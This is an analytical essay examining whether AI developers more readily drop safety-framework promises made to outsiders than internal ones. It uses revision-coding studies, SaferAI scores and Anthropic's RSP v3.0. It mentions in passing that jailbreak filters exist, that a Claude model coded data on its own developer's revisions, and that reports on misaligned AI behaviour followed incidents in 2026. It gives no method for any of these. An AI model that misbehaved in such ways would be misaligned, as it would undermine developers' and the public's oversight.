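On the strict reading, the rate for third-party involvement is slightly below the overall rate and the rate for disclosure is slightly above it, but neither difference means much. The interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. For third-party involvement it is wide, from 36% to 78%, because the category has only 17 changes with an account. Ten of them were silent, and one more silent change would have raised the rate by six percentage points. For the whole interval to lie above 64%, 15 of the 17 would have had to be silent. Disclosure has more changes, but its interval also includes the overall rate.

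In the two categories combined, 39 of 59 changes were silent (66%), compared with 64% in the other seven. This gives no sign that developers are more secretive about changes to outward-facing promises. Governance, which is largely about internal oversight, is the only category whose whole interval is above the overall rate. However, Zhu ran no test across categories, and with nine of them, one could stand out by chance.

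Another problem is that these rates measure how often developers failed to announce a change, and an unannounced change can be an improvement. Testing whether outward-facing promises are easier to cut would require the share of promises weakened in each category, which the published tables don't give. Zhu could easily add this, since his coding sheet records a category and an outcome for every row.

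It might not settle the question for third-party involvement, however. Even if all 20 changes were to existing promises and 15 of them weakened those promises, matching the overall 75%, the interval would run from 53% to 89%. The true rate of weakening for third-party involvement could then be much lower or much higher than for everything else.

### What the categories and pairs leave out

The two categories match the four kinds of outward-facing promise only loosely. The codebook has no category for notifying a government, so those promises would probably count as disclosure. Promises to test derivative versions could fall under scope, trigger or method. For example, Microsoft's six-month rule is under "trigger and threshold", and Zhu codes the edit as a weakening. But the new text lists fine-tuning as a reason to test a model again, so customers with a fine-tuned version may benefit from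 the change.

Another edit removed an outside organisation from a framework without affecting the count for third-party involvement. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI replaced the file without changing the version label. The new file differed only in omitting "AISI" from a list of organisations with which xAI had identified topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu classified the edit under "method" and judged it immaterial, which is reasonable because the sentence described past work.

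The totals also depend on which pairs Zhu counted. His collection contains 19 pairs of consecutive framework versions, and his totals cover 12 of them. He left out five Anthropic revisions because the company's marked-up copies show every edit. The totals omit two other revisions.

The seven missing revisions include two gains for outsiders. Google DeepMind added a clause on informing governments, and Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews. They also include at least one loss, the narrowing of Anthropic's 30-day rule for risky internal models. The category has 20 changes, so adding a few like these could noticeably alter the result.

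### How far to trust the coding

An AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, following Zhu's codebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Three more runs differed from the result on at least one point in 249 rows, so he examined those again. No independent human coder has checked the work, and Zhu wrote both the codebook and the hypothesis. Agreement among models from one family is also weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated coders, because the models may make the same mistakes.

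Claude also judged revisions by Anthropic, the company that makes it. It doesn't seem to have been especially lenient, since the final strict rate for Anthropic's version 3.0 was 67%, slightly above the overall rate.

The second examination barely changed two of the results. The strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, and the share of changed promises that developers weakened, removed or moved fell from 77% to 75%. But the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague announcement. For third-party involvement, the strict rate fell by eight points, from 12 silent changes out of 18 to 10 out of 17.

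Zhu also measured how well different codings agreed on whether a developer had announced a change, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score was about 0.85 across all rows, but only 0.60 to 0.71 for the rows that determine the rates, where the coder had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

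A framework can also have few promises to outsiders because the developer never made them. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored what twelve frameworks promised at one point in time, using 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored discretionary wording lower than firm commitments.

The scores were low, ranging from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these standards are demanding for a young industry, so the gap between what developers promise and what their competitors promise is more informative than the low scores.

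That gap was widest for governance, which includes audits and transparency. The median score was 20%, while a framework combining the best existing answers would have scored 75%. Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. For analysing and evaluating risk, even the combined framework would have scored only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this well for AI. That doesn't explain the weak governance promises, which developers could improve by copying one another's.

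The governance score doesn't isolate promises to outsiders, because it also covers decision-making, internal advice, the board's role and company culture. Scores for internal promises were low too. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. A shortage of outside audits could therefore be part of a general reluctance to promise any kind of check.

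Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research used to include an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The company replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

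xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed in August 2025. It had released Grok 4 the month before, and the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. All three promises faced inward, so developers have clearly been willing to weaken those as well. But three examples can't show which kind developers weaken more often.

The scores are also out of date for Anthropic, because Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy. They don't show how much the 2026 rewrite weakened or strengthened the company's promises.

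### The White House commitments

Neither study measures whether companies do what they promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had signed the commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models or shared information with governments. A company got a point for each action that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had taken.

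The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, an inward-facing promise. Their average on it was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

This does not show that companies keep their outward-facing promises better. A company can protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it, partly because details of its security could help a thief. By contrast, a published report on a new model is itself evidence that the company kept its promise to publish one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company disclosed nothing, not that it broke a promise. The same problem affects the question about sharing information with governments, since companies usually do that in private.

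The study also can't show which promises companies drop, because no company could edit the White House text on its own. Fixed wording prevents companies from quietly weakening a promise, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that they will keep it or show that they have. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making it.

A company with a good record on these commitments could still weaken or remove its other promises. OpenAI scored highest of the sixteen companies on evidence up to December 2024. In April 2025 it weakened its framework's promise of outside access and removed its promise of independent audits.

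## The argument that outward-facing promises are the easiest to cut

The argument that developers find promises to outsiders the easiest to cut has seven premises. Most are true, but several apply equally to promises about a company's internal work, and the best-known cut of 2026 was to an internal promise. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if the required safeguards weren't ready, and added a promise of external review. The argument works better for promises whose loss few people would notice, such as Anthropic's promise to notify the US government.

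### 1. Internal work continues without the promise

A company that deletes its promise to publish biology test results will probably keep running the tests, because its managers need to know what a model can do before they sell it. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it would be insane for the major developers not to test their models before release. Deleting the promise doesn't require anyone inside the company to change their plans, so they have little reason to object.

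However, a public promise can change the internal work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak (trick into answering requests they should refuse). Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have got as far without something like the policy. Anthropic published a report on these safeguards in May 2025. According to Karnofsky, when staff discuss changing a safeguard, someone often points out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report.

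That pressure would disappear if Anthropic stopped publishing, but the filters would still be running the next day. The premise therefore holds in the short run, and any later decline would be hard to trace to the dropped promise.

The argument doesn't apply only to promises to outsiders, because internal caution can also continue without a promise. In November 2026, nine months after giving up its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next flagship model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights better before starting, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

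### 2. The recipient has no contract and cannot enforce the promise

Promises about internal work are harder to cut because they have defenders inside the company. An engineer who has spent a year building a safeguard can argue for keeping the requirement before managers delete it, while an AI institute that was promised notices usually sees the new text only after publication. Legal recourse doesn't explain the difference, since an institute can't sue a company for deleting its promise to send notices, and nobody could have sued Anthropic for deleting its promise to pause.

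This advantage is modest. Karnofsky says people at Anthropic debated whether safety goals would motivate staff as strongly without the threat of a pause, and the company dropped the threat anyway.

Unlike other recipients, governments can turn a promise into law, and Anthropic has repeatedly asked them to. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic said that governments needed to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that in June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that legislation might become necessary because companies might have less incentive to disclose their safety work as models became more powerful. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that by November 2026 he was saying that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

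In these statements, the head of a company that makes such promises largely concedes the premise. The prospect of a law also does little to protect a particular sentence in a framework, because a legislature may take years to act and a company can edit its framework in an afternoon.

### 3. The developer bears the costs at once, while the public shares the benefits

From the first week, a developer that admits outside evaluators has to find them desks, answer their questions and risk a leak. If they find a flaw, the company is embarrassed. The benefit is a slightly lower risk for millions of people who will never hear about it. Mowshowitz thinks burdens like these explain why Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised. Even a company that means well has intellectual property to protect, and protecting it around visitors is expensive and annoying.

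Promises can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Even if Amodei is right, recruits can admire a public Risk Report but are unlikely to know about a private notice to officials, so the recruiting benefit gives companies little reason to keep promises to notify governments.

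A larger problem is that the premise fits a pause better than it fits most promises to outsiders. In June 2026 Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily than several could agree to, but argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A company that pauses loses sales and perhaps its position, while everyone else shares any gain in safety. Emailing an official takes almost no effort by comparison. If companies chose which promises to cut only by the immediate sacrifice involved, they would cut the pause first.

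### 4. Outsiders can see a breach, so deleting the promise is safer than breaking it

If a company promises a report every six months and misses one, outsiders can easily tell. The company can avoid that embarrassment by deleting the promise beforehand. Breaking a promise not to train a model is much easier to hide. In a passage quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that companies would have an enormous incentive to defect quietly. Anthropic was discussing a pause by several companies, but a single company could also leave a pause commitment in its framework and secretly break it.

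But the premise fails for private notices, because outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether the company owed a notice. A company that wants to avoid sending notices could keep the promise without following it and look more responsible than if it had cut the promise.

Outsiders can also see deletions. Steven Adler objected within a day to OpenAI's change on fine-tuned models. But he used to work at OpenAI and had already written about that promise, and most promises don't have an outside reader who knows them that well.

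The premise therefore holds for published reports, and for reviewers who would complain publicly if the company turned them away. It does not explain why a company would delete a promise to notify a government, which is the clearest recorded case of a promise being removed.

### 5. Qualifiers let a promise fade in steps

A company can change "we will consult outside experts" to "we will consult outside experts where feasible", and later to "we may consult outside experts". Each edit looks minor, but the final version no longer commits the company to consulting anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI weakened a promise this way in one step. Its February 2025 draft committed it to notifying law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat, while the August version says "we may notify" them. xAI also softened the document's introduction.

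Companies also weaken promises about internal work. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update a model's safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, it may update the safety case if monitoring after release makes this seem necessary.

Anthropic weakened its pause commitment over two and a half years. Version 1.0 committed the company to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its executives could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 kept a narrower rule that Anthropic would pause training certain models until their security was good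 enough. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Qualifiers make any promise easier to cut, but they fit a little more naturally in promises to outsiders, because dealing with outsiders gives a company plausible reasons to add conditions. An evaluator may be unavailable, a detail may be confidential, or it may be unclear which authority is appropriate. A company can't as easily add "where available" to a promise to secure its own model weights.

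### 6. The recipient may change, lose its mandate or lack capacity

A missing recipient doesn't explain why Anthropic deleted its promise to notify the US government. A company revising its framework might remove a promise because it names a defunct office, but this one named no office, and the American institute had been operating under its new name for eight months when Anthropic deleted the promise.

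A shortage of qualified outsiders better explains weak promises of external review. Karnofsky says Anthropic reserved mandatory review for very capable models because it had almost no experience with the process and the stakes were high. If a reviewer criticised the company unfairly, Anthropic would struggle to respond without revealing confidential details. It also wanted reviewers with no conflicts of interest, who are hard to find because many of its employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

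He admits that the threshold for mandatory review should ideally be lower and that it is so high partly because the team ran out of time to refine it. These are reasons for making a cautious promise, but they don't show that companies cut existing promises because the recipients have become unable to use them.

### 7. Where the law penalises a breach, promising less lowers exposure

Deleting a promise removes one way to incur California's fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company can also keep its more demanding promises in a second document. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has done this by writing one framework for the law and another "for real".

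The incentive applies to internal promises too, because the law makes no exception for them. The fine is also tiny for these companies. UA.News reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. That would pay the maximum fine about 81,000 times.

A public finding that a company had broken its own rules could hurt it more than the fine. A missed deadline is the easiest violation for regulators and auditors to prove, and deadlines are common in promises to outsiders. The law therefore gives companies slightly more incentive to cut precise promises to outsiders than vague promises about internal work, though it gives them the same incentive to cut a precise internal deadline.

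### The decision as an inequality

A company that looks only at its own interests will delete a promise when

C > p × L

where C is the expected cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that outsiders notice the deletion, and L is what the company loses if they do. The numbers below are invented, and each covers a period of two years.

| | Promise to notify a government | Promise to pause training |
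|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping it (C) | $100,000 in staff time and small risks of leaks | 10% chance of a pause that costs $2 billion, or $200 million |
| Chance that outsiders notice the deletion (p) | 20% | 100% |
| Loss if they notice (L) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss from deleting it (p × L) | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Decision | Keep | Delete |

The company keeps its promise to notify outsiders and deletes the internal promise, even though everyone will notice. Deleting the notification promise would do it only a five-hundredth as much harm, but it would gain very little.

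The company would delete the notification promise if the chance of being noticed fell below 10%, and the real chance may well be that low. Williams and Freund list six main changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and the deleted promise to notify the US government isn't among them. Nathan Calvin mentions the pause commitment but not the notification promise in his list of nine complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reprints. Stelling and colleagues had given Anthropic 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies, partly because of the notification promise, but when they mention version 3.0, they refer only to the loss of the pause commitments.

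None of these writers set out to list every change in the revision, which would have been tedious. Zhu counted 86 material changes. Anthropic's account of the revision was more than 14,000 words long but contained only three separately listed items.

A legal penalty can also reverse the answer. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will send a notice late and pay a $1 million fine. That adds $100,000 to the expected cost of keeping the promise, making it equal to the expected loss from deleting the promise. The same fine would barely affect the decision about the pause.

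Whether the company keeps its promise to pause depends mostly on how likely it is to need a pause. If the chance fell from 10% to 4%, the expected cost would be $80 million, and the company would keep the promise. It would also keep the promise if a law made its competitors pause too, and that reduced the cost of a pause from $2 billion to $500 million. This is essentially Anthropic's argument that some safeguards make sense only if the whole industry adopts them.

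The promise also costs less if the company would have paused anyway. If it would have done so in half the cases, the promise adds only $100 million to its expected costs, and keeping the promise is about as good for the company as deleting it. Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company may sometimes pause voluntarily. A company that deletes the promise mainly gains the freedom to decide at the time whether to pause.

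Companies can also influence p, because they write the changelog. Suppose that announcing it had deleted the notification promise would cost the company $400,000, since candour makes people less angry, while being caught deleting it silently would cost the full $1 million. Silence then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of being caught is below 40%. With a famous promise like the pause, everyone will find out either way, so the company might as well explain itself.

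This fits what Anthropic did in version 3.0, but it doesn't prove that the company calculated anything. Someone summarising a long revision would naturally explain the biggest change and leave out a one-sentence promise. By Zhu's strict standard, companies failed to announce 23 of the 31 removals in revisions that came with an account of the changes.

The inequality also assumes that the company cares only about its own losses. If its managers want officials to have the warning and are willing to pay $150,000 to provide it, keeping the promise has no net cost, and they will keep it even if nobody checks.

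### Cost as the better predictor

The opposing view is that companies cut promises that are burdensome to keep, whoever benefits from them. The table applies this view to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, using rough judgments of how burdensome the promises are.

| Promise | Direction | Cost of keeping it | What happened in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Inward | Very high | Softened to apply only while Anthropic has a significant lead |
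| Protect model weights from state-backed thieves | Inward | Very high | Became a recommendation to the industry |
| Keep a list of capabilities that need more investigation | Inward | Low | Removed |
| Notify the US government about models that need stronger protections | Outward | Low | Removed |
| Commission a compliance review about once a year | Outward | Fairly low | Kept |
| Commission external reviews of some Risk Reports | Outward | Low until a model qualifies | Added |

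Anthropic softened or dropped both of its very demanding promises, and both were about its internal work. It kept some of the less demanding ones and weakened or dropped others, whether they were internal or outward-facing. The effort required also helps explain why Anthropic could add external review, which involved no immediate work.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision supports the opposing view less clearly. It weakened an expensive internal promise by adding an exception for competitors' releases, but it also dropped the promise of independent audits, which would have cost far less than holding back a product for months. Six promises in one company's revision are too few to establish a rule, and a list that included other promises might show a different pattern.

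Another argument for the opposing view is that promises to outsiders return quickly. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on misaligned behaviour, both companies let in embedded evaluators, and six companies accepted some form of outside audit, all within a few months. If public pressure can restore such promises that fast, cutting one may do little lasting damage.

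However, the companies made these promises outside their safety frameworks, and the new promises didn't restore the dropped ones. Neither company promised then to notify the US government when a model crosses a threshold. An institute can't plan around promises that companies make after a scandal and may abandon once attention fades.

Internal precautions returned at about the same time, also in a weaker form. Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve future models, according to InfoCom. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also wrote in November that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". He made this promise in brackets in the middle of an essay and named no test that would trigger it.

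### Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0

Karnofsky argues for dropping the pause commitment partly because of cost, but his best argument is about honesty. In 2023 he wanted such policies to push companies to improve their safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says voluntary pauses were never a central aim.

In Karnofsky's experience, a public goal motivates a company when it is ambitious but achievable. Protecting against jailbreaks was such a goal, but reaching the next level of Anthropic's old policy was not, because people generally understood that level to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought they might well need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without pausing or nearly pausing, possibly for years.

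He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. He expects uncertainty like that over Anthropic's biology results to last a long time, and a company that paused during it might seem to be raising a false alarm.

The commitment made it harder to assess the models honestly, because Anthropic might have to stop work if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

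A promise with drastic consequences creates a serious problem because it gives the company a reason to distort the test that triggers it. A promise to notify officials creates much less of a problem, because an official who learns that a model has crossed a threshold may ask awkward questions, but the company can carry on working. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports dropping the pause commitment but gives almost no support to dropping the promise to notify.

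His defence also depends on promises to outsiders. He accepts that nothing in version 3.0 forces a company to write a good Risk Report. He expects pressure to come from outside observers, who can compare different companies' reports. That works only if companies keep publishing and hide little of importance, so each outward-facing promise Anthropic cuts weakens the case for loosening its internal commitments.

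### Honest limits and the risk of imitation

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reach a similar conclusion by comparing Anthropic's options. It could have honoured the pause commitment, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception for competitors' behaviour, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

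They do think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit commitment would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a worrying Risk Report. They also suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models. The deleted notice is another promise Anthropic could have kept while being just as honest about its limits, because nothing prevented the company from giving notice.

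Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that some companies might use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports or anything similar. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

The evidence for this is mixed. Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule for high-risk models two months after Anthropic's version 3.0. That looks like imitation, but such revisions can take a year, as Anthropic's did, so Meta may have started its own before it saw version 3.0. Zhu's figures for three revisions between April and June 2026 don't show a general retreat. Google DeepMind weakened, removed or moved 6 of the 16 existing promises it materially changed, and Meta did so with 11 of 24. Only xAI weakened, removed or moved most of the promises it changed, 24 of 34, and it had already done much the same in August 2025.

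An earlier change fits the worry about imitation better. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors' behaviour in October 2024, and OpenAI added a comparable clause in April 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind began to allow deployment decisions to take into account how much risk a model adds beyond its competitors' models. The order doesn't prove that either company copied Anthropic, since all three faced the same competition. But if companies imitate each other's exceptions, they seem to have begun well before version 3.0.

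Good practices may spread as well. Mowshowitz praises risk reports from OpenAI and sometimes Google, and says they often reveal things that embarrass the companies. Williams and Freund had hoped others would follow Anthropic in this way.

### Easy to cut and often cut

A promise is easy to cut if deleting it does the company little harm. For companies to cut such promises often, they must also have a reason to. In the invented example, the company cuts its promise to pause, even though the notification promise would be far easier to cut.

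The argument's best support is that companies meet little resistance when they cut promises to outsiders. These promises have fewer defenders inside the company, their recipients can't enforce them, and day-to-day work continues without them. This makes private promises, especially promises to notify governments, very easy to cut. Promises to publish are somewhat harder to cut because readers will notice if the reports stop. The premises about immediate costs, qualifiers and legal exposure are largely true, but they also apply to internal promises, sometimes more strongly. Changes in the recipient explain very little about why companies drop these promises.

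"Easiest" is still too strong a word, even for notification promises. In the same revision, Anthropic just as quietly removed its promise to keep a list of capabilities that needed more investigation. The list was internal, and few people outside the company had reason to ask about it. The number of people who would notice and object seems to matter more than whether a promise faces inward or outward. The figures on how often companies weaken each kind of promise don't yet settle the question.

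Promises that are easy to cut are most at risk when a company rewrites its whole framework. Someone then has to decide to carry each promise over, rather than decide to delete it as in a small revision, so a promise with no defenders can disappear without anyone having a reason to remove it. Zhu traced 69 promises from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.0 and found that the company had weakened, removed or moved 56 of them. In the much smaller revision that followed, it left 56 of 60 promises unchanged and weakened four.

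OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also a rewrite, in which it weakened, removed or moved 30 of the 41 promises that Zhu traced. The company is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. Evaluators who rely on the promises in section 5.2, and officials who want a promise of notification, have more to gain by asking OpenAI about them before it publishes the new version than by looking for them afterwards.
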